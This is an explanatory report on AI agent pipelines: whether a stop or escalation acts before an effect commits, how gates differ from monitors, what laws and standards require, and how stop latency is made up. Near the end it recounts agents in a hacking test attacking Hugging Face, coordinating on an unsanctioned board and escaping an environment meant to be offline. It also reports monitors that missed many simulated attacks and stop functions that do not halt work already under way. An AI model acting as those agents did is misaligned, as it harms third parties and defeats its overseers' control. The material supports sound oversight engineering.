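# Whether a stop or escalation can be shown to act before the next step of an AI pipeline

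## What does it mean for a stop to act before the next step?

An AI pipeline is a series of automated steps, at least one of them run by an AI model, and each step can start without a person. Businesses build them to answer customers, change databases, deploy software and authorise payments. Some steps only read or calculate. Others have an effect, meaning they change something outside the pipeline, such as a bank balance, a customer's inbox or a stored record. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake in a chat often stays text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file or make an unintended transfer of money.

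A stop is an order, from a person or a program, for a running pipeline to produce no further effects. An escalation hands a pending decision to a person and holds the affected step until that person answers. Either one protects people only if it acts before the effect it is meant to prevent, and pipeline steps often follow one another within seconds.

### A refund with a clock beside it

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's support agent that a parcel never arrived. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, refunds $80 and emails the customer. The model only writes text, including requests for actions, which are called tool calls. The program around the model passes each tool call to a tool that can carry it out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program the harness. The times below are illustrative.

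| Time | What happens | Effect outside the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | The agent reads the ticket | None |
| 10:00:02.0 | The agent looks up the order | None |
| 10:00:05.0 | The model writes a tool call for an $80 refund | None yet |
| 10:00:06.0 | The harness dispatches the call to the refund tool | None yet |
| 10:00:07.2 | The refund tool submits the refund to the payment company | The refund commits |
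| 10:00:10.0 | The email tool hands a confirmation to the mail server | The email commits |

The commit point is the moment after which the step that caused an effect can no longer withhold it. This definition follows *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint on the stop functions of agent software. In the preprint, an effect happens once the tool cannot take it back on its own, such as when it hands off an email for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. The refund tool passes that point at 10:00:07.2, a little over a second after dispatch.

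Now suppose a supervisor realises the ticket is fraudulent and presses Stop at 10:00:05.5. The harness has the tool call but has not passed it on. If it checks for a stop order before starting each tool, it prevents both the refund and the email. If it checks only once per round of work, a tool can still start after the supervisor presses Stop, a weakness Joshi notes in this design.

At 10:00:06.5, the stop has reached the harness but not the refund tool. The tool can still withhold the refund, but only if the stop is forwarded to it and it acts on the stop. Two common protocols don't guarantee that it will. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) passes tasks between agents. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing failures in multi-agent systems, reports that the receiver of an MCP cancel message "is not obligated to actually stop the work"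 and that A2A attempts cancellation without guaranteeing success. This stop can therefore prevent the email, but the refund may still go through.

Joshi found a clear example in his own desktop harness. In its single-command mode, he interrupted a command that takes 30 seconds. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command kept running and finished its side effect. The same harness had passed his test that no new tool starts after a stop. The two results are consistent because preventing new work does not stop work already under way.

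By 10:00:08.0 the refund has committed, so a stop can prevent only the email. *Canceling a refund*, a help page from the payment company Stripe, gives merchants "a very short window" to cancel by hand from Stripe's dashboard, if the refund can be canceled at all. Cancellation by software is more limited, because *Cancel a refund*, the reference for Stripe's programming interface, allows it only for refunds that still await some action by the customer. Otherwise, to recover the money, the merchant has to create a new charge for the same amount, which a fraudulent customer has good reason to ignore.

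A commit therefore need not be irreversible. After it, the tool can no longer withhold the effect, and any attempt to undo it counts as repair. Other definitions use a different moment. *Cordon* (2026), a design for grouping agent actions into transactions, counts a side effect as committed when it becomes durable or visible from outside. By that definition, a draft that the agent saves to a shared folder may be committed long before anyone sends it. Anyone who claims that a stop came in time therefore has to say which moment they measured against.

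A related term, the commitment event, is defined from the supervisor's point of view. It means an action with an outside consequence that oversight can no longer reliably prevent once the action is taken. Submitting a transaction is a commitment event, and dispatching a call to an external tool can be one. In the refund example, the tool can withhold the refund until 10:00:07.2, but if it ignores cancel messages, the supervisor can no longer stop the refund after 10:00:06.0, which is 1.2 seconds earlier.

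To act before the commitment event, the supervisor needs a signal specific enough to act on, enough time to act, authority over the refund path, and a rule for what to do with a suspicious ticket. A supervisor who sees the fraud at 10:00:03 but has no permission to block refunds cannot stop this one, however quick the alarm.

### Why the next step has to mean the next effect

"Before the next step" is imprecise because a "step" has no fixed size. Joshi defines a step as one request to the model plus all the tool runs that follow it. Under that definition, the refund and the email could both belong to one step, and a stop that took effect only after the step ended would let both commit.

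After a stop at 10:00:05.5, the model might spend four more seconds drafting a confirmation that nobody receives. Khan therefore excludes from his definition any computation before the commit point, as well as submitting a request to a checkpoint that may refuse it. Log activity after the stop doesn't prove that the stop failed, and an inactive model doesn't prove that the stop came in time, since a refund call may have left the harness half a second earlier.

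Some computations and lookups are exceptions. Model calls cost money, so when a stop enforces a spending limit, the computation itself is the harm. A lookup can also affect things outside the pipeline if it sends the customer's details to an external search service. It is therefore useful to ask what each step changes outside the pipeline.

"Next" also refers to the order in which effects commit, which can differ from the order in the workflow diagram. If the harness runs a refund and the email announcing it in parallel, and the refund waits for approval, the email goes out first and the customer reads about a refund that may not be issued.

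Khan states the expectation as four conditions. First, while a run waits for approval, no effect that the approval is supposed to control may happen. Second, a rejected effect never happens. Third, after a resume, each intended effect happens at most once. Fourth, after the caller observes a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run happens.

The last condition applies only from the moment the caller sees the confirmation. A refund that commits between the press of the button and the word "cancelled" does not violate it, though the supervisor would surely object. That interval is part of the stop latency, which is the time from the event that calls for a stop to the moment when no further effect can commit. The effects that commit during the stop latency are the overshoot. The four conditions also do not require anyone ever to make a decision, so a system that holds a refund for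 a month satisfies them all.

To act before the next step, an escalation must hold the action until a person decides. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, gives an example similar to the refund. A support agent tries to cancel an order with a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. Instead of running the tool, the software records an interruption and returns the state of the run. The shop's application approves or rejects the cancellation, perhaps hours later, and the same run resumes from there. If the software had emailed a manager but cancelled the order without waiting, the manager would have had no decision to make. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, lists this as one way human approval fails, since the request can arrive after the meaningful decision.

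### Gates hold, monitors race

A gate is a check that an effect must pass before its commit point, and it can hold or refuse the effect. A monitor may run the same fraud-detection code, but it watches the steps and raises an alarm without holding anything.

Suppose the fraud check takes two seconds and starts when the refund call is ready to leave, at 10:00:06.0. If the check is a monitor, it raises the alarm at 10:00:08.0, which is 0.8 seconds too late to stop the refund but early enough to stop the email, with two seconds to spare. If it is a gate, it holds the call until 10:00:08.0 and then refuses it, and this would work just as well if the check took a minute. However, the gate also delays every honest customer's refund.

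In some products, a single setting determines whether a check must finish before the model starts. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a documentation page for its agent-building toolkit, describes automatic checks on user input. By default, such a check runs alongside the model, which may already have run tools when the check fails. Developers can turn off the parallel setting to make the check finish first. Readers of a design document can't tell from the word "guardrail" alone which setting the developer chose or what the check covers. These input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, so OpenAI advises developers who need a check on every custom tool call to place it next to the tool that creates the side effect.

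Whether a check can stop a step also depends on when it runs. Claude Code, a coding agent, lets users attach their own checks, called hooks. A hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, but one that runs afterward can only report an error back to the model because, according to Anthropic's documentation, the tool has already run.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) formalizes this distinction by separating observation events from decision events. An observation event reports an activity without holding the operation, while a decision event comes before the operation and holds it while the checks run. An event's label does not establish which kind it is, because software may mark an MCP request "before" and still only observe it if the developer configured the connection for observation. A late verdict can support a later reaction but cannot prevent the occurrence that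 prompted it.

A monitor that is too late to stop one action may still stop a later one. *SARC* (2026), a design for building governance rules into agent systems, reserves a separate place for an auditor that runs after each action and before the agent's next step. The auditor cannot undo the refund, but if the pipeline waits for its answer, it can stop the email from going out or block a second refund to the same fraudster. It then acts as a gate for that later effect.

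Holding a call also gives a checkpoint time to find out whether to release it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for enforcing security rules on agents, considers a checkpoint that can only release or refuse. It must decide as soon as the refund call arrives, based on what has happened so far. Whether the shop really owes this customer $80 may depend on where the instruction came from and what the shop intended, so an instant decision will sometimes block honest refunds and sometimes let fraudulent ones through.

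How long the gate can hold an effect without trouble depends on the effect. Changes to stored data can go into a staging area. An email can wait while the agent continues, if the agent needs no reply. Holding a refund blocks the agent if the next step needs the refund number. When the gate refuses an effect, it has to report the refusal to the agent, or the agent will go on to write that the refund is on its way.

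### Three claims about a stop, and the evidence for each

Someone who says a pipeline has a working stop may mean that a stop function exists, that it acted before the next step in one recorded run, or that it will do so in every run under stated assumptions. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

Documentation or source code is enough to show that a stop function exists. Zhu and Cai grade sources by the claims they can support. A technical specification is good evidence for the messages and states it defines, but poor evidence that any implementation follows them. A vendor's product page can show that a function exists and how the vendor intends it to work, but Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. It is still worth checking that a stop exists, because some systems have none or only a limited one. According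 to the comparison in *Airlock*, version 1.15.28 of CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has limits on time and iterations but no stop or cancel function. A2A lets an operator cancel a single task but has no command to cancel all tasks.

Showing that a stop came in time on one occasion requires a record made at the commit point. Khan's test programs write their only log entry there, so each run shows whether the stop came in time. Joshi's interrupted command shows why an on-screen message cannot replace such a record. The record must also show that an effect was pending, because if the agent never asked for a refund, the absence of one is not evidence that the stop worked. Ferrando therefore keeps rejected attempts in the audit history, separate from completed effects. For the shop, good evidence would be a refund call at 10:00:06.0, a refusal that cites the stop order, and an account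 at the payment company showing no refund for the customer's purchase. Clocks on two machines can disagree, so timestamps alone cannot establish the order of these entries.

Even a perfect record covers only one run, with the stop at one moment. Joshi reports that one of his stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and he found no cause. Repeating a test can estimate how often a given version fails under given conditions, and for many purposes that rate is what matters. A recorded failure is stronger evidence than a recorded success, because one run where the stated assumptions held and the refund still committed after the stop disproves the claim that the stop works in every run. Khan relies on this when he uses small test programs to show that a failure can happen and how, and he treats its frequency as a separate question.

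The claim about every run needs an argument, because nobody can test every run. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety guarantees for agents, calls a gate sound if the committed actions stay safe for every possible stream of proposed actions. A gate that refuses everything is sound, so the paper adds a second property, transparency, which means that the gate never blocks or alters an action in a stream that complies with the rules.

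Ferrando proves prevention by induction. Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far, *x* the effect now waiting, and *L* the set of safe sequences, where every beginning of a safe sequence is also safe. The gate releases *x* only if *u* followed by *x* belongs to *L*. The sequence starts empty, which is safe. A refusal leaves *u* unchanged, and a release extends it to another member of *L*, so the completed effects always form a safe sequence. To cover a stop, the sequences must include the stop order as well as the effects, so that a refund after the order falls outside *L*.

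All the difficulty sits in the four assumptions, and the refund example can break each of them:

1. Every effect passes through the gate. If the agent can also open a command line and find the payment company's key there, it has a second route.
2. Checks and effects happen strictly one after another, so that the gate judges the true current state. If the gate finds no stop order at 10:00:07.0, the order arrives at 10:00:07.1 and the refund leaves at 10:00:07.2, the gate has worked from stale information. Ferrando requires check and release to form one indivisible operation when several things happen at once, and notes that an ordered log does not provide this.
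3. The gate rejects every unsafe effect, and the pipeline has to wait for its verdict. A fraud check that misses a forged ticket fails here. A plain stop has it easier, since the gate only needs to know that the order exists.
4. A refusal or a breakdown of the gate blocks the effect, which engineers call failing closed. *Airlock* records that some errors in CrewAI's check before a tool call have the opposite result, and the call goes ahead.

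Evidence for the claim about every run therefore includes both a proof and an inspection of the actual installation. The inspection covers which credentials the agent can reach, what the gate does when the network drops, and whether anything can intervene between the check and the release. Khan sets a similar condition on the gate he built. Its guarantee holds under complete mediation, meaning that every effect must pass through the gate.

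## What do laws and standards require about the speed of a stop?

In the refund example, the supervisor pressed Stop at 10:00:05.5, which was 1.7 seconds before the refund committed. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop function for some systems but sets no time limit for the stop to take effect. The rules for machine guarding and automated trading are more exact, although the best-known ones don't set a maximum number of seconds either.

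### A stop button without a stopping time

Most of the Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) sort common kinds of agent by the rules that apply to them. On their reading, a customer-service agent that issues refunds is subject only to the Act's transparency duties, unless a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. The online shop may therefore have no legal duty to provide a stop button. An agent that ranks job applicants and drafts rejection emails is high-risk.

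The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply such a system in a form that lets people oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate". Two of the abilities listed in paragraph 4 concern stopping. Under point (d), overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

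Suppose the recruitment agent also sends its emails, and a manager notices that it is rejecting everyone over 50. She presses Stop, and 12 more rejections go out before the agent halts. It's unclear whether the system complies, because point (e) sets no limit on how long the system can take to halt or how much it can do in the meantime, and Article 14 doesn't define a safe state.

A regulator could still object that Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and that the stated purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risk. A stop that regularly comes after the harm does little to meet that requirement or serve that purpose. The provider could answer that point (d) mentions reversing an output, so the legislators must have expected some corrections after the event, and that the manager can write to the 12 applicants. Both arguments seem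 reasonable, but neither sets a specific time limit for a stop.

Paragraph 5 is stricter because it fixes the order of events. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This check is a gate, so it works however long the two people take. The requirement for two people does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

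*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines real-time oversight by the order of events and gives no figure in seconds. A person halts, changes or overrides a single output before harm or a breach of rules occurs. Slower oversight aims to prevent future harm and may use data collected over days or weeks. By that definition, a stop button that never stops the current email in time provides only the slower kind, even if someone watches the screen all day.

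Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood before the amendments of July 2026, deployers must act when they have reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed. They must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay", and must suspend use of the system. In the English text, the phrase about delay applies to the duty to inform, and there is no similar wording for the duty to suspend, though it would be odd to read this as permission to wait.

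Article 26 also sets a deadline in hours, but it applies to requesting authorisation. When police use a system to search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person, they generally have to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the linked personal data. This escalation therefore doesn't pause the search, which can run before anyone has approved it.

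The remaining duties concern records. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Providers must keep the logs for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*), and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

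A stop order would presumably count as a relevant event, but these general requirements don't mention one. A company could keep its logs for the full six months and still have no record of when its system became unable to send any more rejection emails.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to high-risk AI in products covered by EU product safety law from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

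Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could buy a recruitment pipeline in November 2027 and run it for years without the stop function that the same product would need a month later. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

A harmonised standard might still set a numerical limit on stopping time. This is a technical document that providers can follow to gain a legal presumption that they comply. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues report that it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and that the European standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of that year. Its public description lists the subjects it covers but doesn't show whether it will include a stopping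 time. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union cite the late standards as one reason companies have found compliance harder than expected.

Meanwhile, companies have to work from guidance. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published a non-binding guide to human oversight that uses a smart insulin pump as one of its two running examples. The speed of a stop matters for a pump because nobody can withdraw a dose once it is in the patient's body. The guide's commentary on the stop button explains it only as a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both, and gives no time within which the system should stop.

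The lack of a number also makes compliance harder to check. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, built software that looks for gaps in companies' answers to AI Act questionnaires. They count it as a gap if overseers cannot disregard, override and reverse outputs "within operational response time", a phrase they added to the Act's requirements without attaching a figure. For log retention, they could compare the stated period with the legal six months. The software classified every log-retention instance correctly, though the full test set had only 41 questionnaire items from nine systems. It's hard to see how anyone could make the same comparison for a stop without a figure.

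### Who has to build the stop, and who has to use it

The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, whose ten principles include interruptibility. The people in charge of an agent must be able to halt it, redirect it or undo what it has done "at any point", and the agent must have no way to interfere with these controls.

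Developers have to build the shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. A line in the prompt telling the model to obey a stop would not be enough. Developers should also offer milder interventions, ranging from slowing the agent down, to pausing and isolating it, to ending the run, and a way to redirect it without abandoning the whole workflow. Deployers decide what should trigger an intervention, in proportion to the severity of the problem. Whoever controls the agent's environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, has to reverse the agent's effects where necessary.

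For the recruitment agent, the software company would build the pause function, the employer would decide that a sudden run of rejections triggers it, and the hosting platform might restore the altered applicant records. Each of them adds to the stop latency. The employer's threshold determines how many rejections occur before the alarm, the software company's code determines how fast the pause spreads, and the platform may have emails waiting to go out. The principle makes nobody responsible for the total latency. The phrase "at any point" describes when an operator may intervene, but not how soon the intervention takes effect.

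Bengio and colleagues also describe what governments have published. A Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends that kill switches run on a control system separate from the agent. It also recommends that organisations define checkpoints that need human approval, "especially before sensitive actions are executed", and includes irreversible actions among the triggers. Requiring approval before an action would help the 12 applicants more than one-click control, because a click can still come too late. The Consensus is voluntary, and its authors call it a scientific consensus rather than a policy document.

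### Machine guards turn stopping time into distance

The EU amendment removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the annex of the Machinery Regulation, through further acts that apply by 2 August 2028. This connects AI with machine building, where the international standard ISO 13855 already provides a method for calculating whether a stop comes soon enough.

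Take a press with a light curtain, a row of light beams in front of the moving parts. When a hand breaks a beam, the press begins to stop, but the hand keeps moving while the press slows down. The curtain must therefore stand far enough away that the movement ends before the hand arrives. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *C*

where *S* is the distance in millimetres and *K* is the speed of approach in millimetres per second. *T* is the overall stopping time in seconds, from the moment the hand trips the curtain until the dangerous movement has ended. *C* is a supplement for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. The 2024 edition splits the supplement into separate terms but keeps the product of speed and time.

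Suppose the curtain detects objects 30 mm thick. For an upright curtain of this type, the supplement is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm, and the standard assumes that a hand approaches at 2,000 mm per second. If the curtain takes 0.02 seconds to react and the press takes another 0.13 seconds to stop, *T* is 0.15 seconds and the minimum distance is 2,000 × 0.15 + 128 = 428 mm. If the brake wears and the press takes 0.05 seconds longer to stop, the hand can travel another 100 mm, so a curtain at 428 mm is too close.

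The formula sets no maximum stopping time. A slow press can be safe if the light curtain is further away, though this takes more floor space. *T* also includes detection time, which a figure for the brake alone omits. A software company also omits detection time if it measures the speed of its pause function from the moment someone presses the button.

### Trading rules and the 45 minutes at Knight Capital

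Automated trading resembles an AI pipeline more closely, since its effects are messages to other companies' computers. Article 12 of the EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6), requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

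The rule covers only "unexecuted" orders, which makes execution the commit point. The kill function can withdraw an order waiting at an exchange but cannot undo a completed trade. The rule gives no figure for "immediately", although Article 16 of RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Separate EU rules specify how closely trading clocks must agree, which helps investigators reconstruct the sequence of events.

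In the United States, the market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that check each order before it enters the market. The controls must reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, or if it appears erroneous because of its price or size or because it duplicates another order. The thresholds are in money and quantity, so the rule does not need to specify a stopping time.

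The SEC first enforced this rule against Knight Capital, a large American broker, over the events of 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The setting that activated the new function on the seven servers activated an abandoned function on the eighth. That function split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, so the abandoned function could no longer detect when an order had been filled and kept sending smaller orders.

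The system produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and lost over $460 million on them. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. While trading continued, engineers made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there as well.

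A five-second alarm would have been far better than letting the trading run for 45 minutes, but a gate would have helped much more. Knight made four million trades in that time, an average of almost 1,500 a second, so more than 7,000 could have gone through before the alarm sounded, and more while somebody decided what to do. The account that collected the positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that blocked orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit could have halted the trading within roughly the first second, before anyone understood the problem.

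### What an AI pipeline can borrow

The limit on quantity is the easiest rule to transfer to an AI pipeline. The online shop can cap the total its agent may refund in an hour, and the employer can cap the number of rejections sent before a person reviews them. The cap limits the overshoot even if nobody notices the fault and the stop button fails. However, it doesn't prevent a single bad refund below the cap, and a low cap delays legitimate work on busy days.

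A kill function is harder to copy for an AI pipeline. An exchange holds unexecuted orders in a standard form and accepts cancellations for them, so a trading firm can list its open orders and withdraw them. An AI pipeline may have an email at one company, a refund at another and a database change at a third, each with its own cancellation rules. Some actions can be cancelled only for a very short time or not at all, as Stripe's documentation shows. The duty to trace each order to its source would also be useful for agents, because an operator who can't tell which run requested a payment can hardly stop that run alone.

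Software can usefully follow the machine formula by measuring the whole delay, including detection, and then allowing a margin of time longer than that. If a shop measures that its automatic fraud alarm and stop together never take more than 4 seconds, it can delay every refund by 5 seconds. This only works if the measurement still holds under bad conditions, such as a slow network or an overloaded server. Engineers can measure a press's stopping time repeatedly on the same brake, but there is no comparable maximum for how long a person takes to notice a forged ticket.

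The other variable, *K*, is harder to limit for an AI agent. Engineers can study how fast people's hands move, and a hand has to pass through the curtain. An agent's next action may come a few milliseconds after the last one, and it may come from a second agent, a queue or a scheduled task that the supervisor isn't watching. With no upper limit on *K*, no distance is large enough. Where a person could reach the danger before the machine stops, machine builders use a guard that stays locked until the movement has ended. The EU's rule for biometric matches similarly bars the deployer from acting until two people have confirmed the match. A law that applied this approach to AI pipelines would have to specify which effects must wait and whose approval releases them, but it would not need to set a stopping time in seconds.

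## How much time does a stop have, and where does it go?

Like the stopping time of a press, an AI pipeline's stop latency is the sum of several delays. It has four parts:

*D* = detection + decision + delivery + enforcement

Detection runs from the event that calls for a stop until an alarm reaches a person or program that can order one. Decision runs from the alarm to the order. Delivery carries the order to every place where effects leave the pipeline. Enforcement runs from when the order arrives there until no further effect can commit. If effects leave from several places, the stop is complete only when enforcement has finished at all of them.

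Suppose the online shop's fraud check flags a forged ticket after 20 seconds. The supervisor reads the alarm and presses Stop 37 seconds later. The stop signal takes 2 seconds to reach the refund tool, which needs 1 more second to cancel the pending refund. *D* is then 60 seconds. A stop button with no delay in delivery or enforcement would reduce it to 57 seconds. An instant fraud check that triggers the stop automatically would reduce it to 3.

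### How many effects get through

If a pipeline produces effects at a constant rate of *r* per second, about *rD* of them commit during a stop latency of *D* seconds. An agent that sends a refund every ten seconds (*r* = 0.1) sends six during a latency of 60 seconds. With a latency of 3 seconds, *rD* is 0.3, so if the refunds leave at regular intervals, one gets through in three cases out of ten.

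Refunds usually leave at irregular intervals. If they occur at random and independently of one another (a Poisson process), the overshoot still averages *rD*, but it varies from one stop to the next. If we divide *D* into *n* short slices, the probability of a refund in any one slice is about *rD*/*n*, so the chance that no refund gets through is about (1 − *rD*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rD*).

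| Agents, each with one effect every ten seconds | Stop latency | Average overshoot | Chance that nothing gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 | 60 seconds | 6 | 0.25% |
| 50 | 3 seconds | 15 | About 3 in 10 million |
| 50 | 60 seconds | 300 | Practically zero |

The formula also gives the time available for a stop. For a 95% chance that nothing gets through, the shop must keep *rD* below about 0.05. That allows half a second for one agent and a hundredth of a second for fifty, which is too little time for a supervisor to press a button. A gate avoids the problem for the effects it covers.

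The rate has to count effects, which can be much rarer than steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. The run had only two effects outside the agent: a renamed user account and a message sent to the wrong colleague. Using the rate of actions in the formula would overestimate the overshoot almost fiftyfold. The agent spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, so a stop during that time would have prevented neither effect.

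Both formulas also assume a constant rate, but the rate may change when agents can learn from each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, into the attack. More than 50 agents posted on an unsanctioned message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 used it between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Hundreds of them were using one agent's discovery within hours.

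If the number of agents grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the overshoot is (*r*/*g*)(e^(*gD*) − 1), where *r* is the initial rate of effects. If one agent commits an effect every ten seconds and the number of agents doubles every hour, about 7,800 effects commit in four hours, compared with 1,440 if the agent had remained alone. Stopping an hour earlier would more than halve the overshoot.

Agents that copy one another also produce effects in bursts. At the same average rate, bursts make it more likely that a given stop lets nothing through, but more gets through in the worst cases. If an operator has seen ten stops let nothing through, all ten may have happened between bursts.

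### The price of a five-second poll

Delivery is the easiest part of the latency to measure. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) tests a broker, a program that changes cloud infrastructure on behalf of agents that have no credentials to do so themselves. For each change, an agent needs a certificate from an earlier approval, and the certificate carries a number that was current at the time. To stop all pending changes, an operator raises the current number, and the broker then refuses certificates with the old one.

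The broker polls a central service for the current number every five seconds and uses a cached copy between polls. A stop order that arrives at a random moment therefore waits 2.5 seconds on average and 5 at worst. He and Yu measured a mean delay of 2.6 seconds and a maximum of 5.2. The small excess fits their explanation that network delay adds to the polling interval.

If fifty agents each produced one effect every ten seconds, the mean delay would let 13 effects through and the maximum delay 26. The cache saves very little time in return. Checking the cached number took a median of 0.03 milliseconds, and fetching a fresh one took 2.40. The broker's other work already added about 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, and about 137 milliseconds to a change at Amazon's cloud service. Fetching the number every time would have raised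 the Kubernetes figure by less than 10% and the Amazon figure by less than 2%.

A better reason for caching, which He and Yu mention, is that thousands of brokers could overload the central service with frequent requests. But they recommend the broker for risky changes that happen rarely, and for those a fresh check seems the better choice.

The delay also grows with the number of brokers. If *n* brokers poll independently at an interval *P*, the last one receives the order after *nP*/(*n* + 1) on average. For the three copies in the experiment, that would be 3.75 seconds. The measured mean is closer to the mean expected for one copy, so a company with many brokers should plan for the maximum delay.

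A broken network could delay the stop order indefinitely. To prevent this, the cached number expires after five seconds, and the broker then refuses every change until it can reach the central service again. This means the broker can halt changes even if the order never arrives. In 1,000 test cases with a simulated loss of contact, it refused every request once the cache had expired. The drawback is that a failure of the central service also halts all legitimate changes within about five seconds.

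These figures describe the refusal of new requests and exclude anything the broker has already let through, including temporary credentials that can remain valid for 60 seconds or 15 minutes. Enforcing a stop can take much longer than delivering it, as happened with the 30-second command that Joshi interrupted.

### Alarms that never come

Detection may take a long time or fail altogether. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports figures from Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only 8 of the 40 every time.

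The other 12 attacks must have been caught in at least one trial and missed in at least one. The success rate across all 400 chances to catch an attack is therefore between 23% and 47%. Axios also gives a catch rate of 50%, which fits these trials only if a single success in ten trials counts as catching the attack, whereas a company facing a real attack may get only one chance.

When a monitor misses some failures, catching more of them can reduce overshoot more than stopping faster. Suppose an agent that produces one effect every ten seconds goes wrong and would run for an hour if nobody stopped it, producing 360 effects. A monitor catches half of such cases immediately and misses the rest, and each stop takes 3 seconds. The average overshoot, counted as effects produced after the agent goes wrong, is about 180. An instant stop would reduce that average by 0.15 effects. If the monitor caught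 three quarters of the cases, the average would fall to about 90.

Repeating the check doesn't necessarily help. A monitor with an independent 20% chance of noticing each bad step would take five steps on average to notice one. But half of Anthropic's simulated attacks escaped detection ten times out of ten, which suggests that the monitoring had blind spots where an eleventh check would probably fail too. The attacks were designed for the test, so the share of ordinary accidents that go unnoticed could be quite different.

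The evidence for an alarm often exists before anyone acts on it. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. At the median, the error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came after another 67% of the run. In a 30-step run, the error would enter at about step 5, leaving about 20 steps to catch it. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, but no agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

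These numbers suggest that more time wouldn't have helped many of these agents. However, a language model made the annotations. It read each run only once and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of its 96 records. It also had the whole log, so it could recognise a contradiction that may have looked like noise at the time. The study includes almost no successful runs, so it can't show how often a monitor that reacted to every contradiction would stop an agent that was doing fine.

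### Eight days at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack includes a timeline. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. All times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take an affected internal server offline |
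| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data to an agent for the first time |
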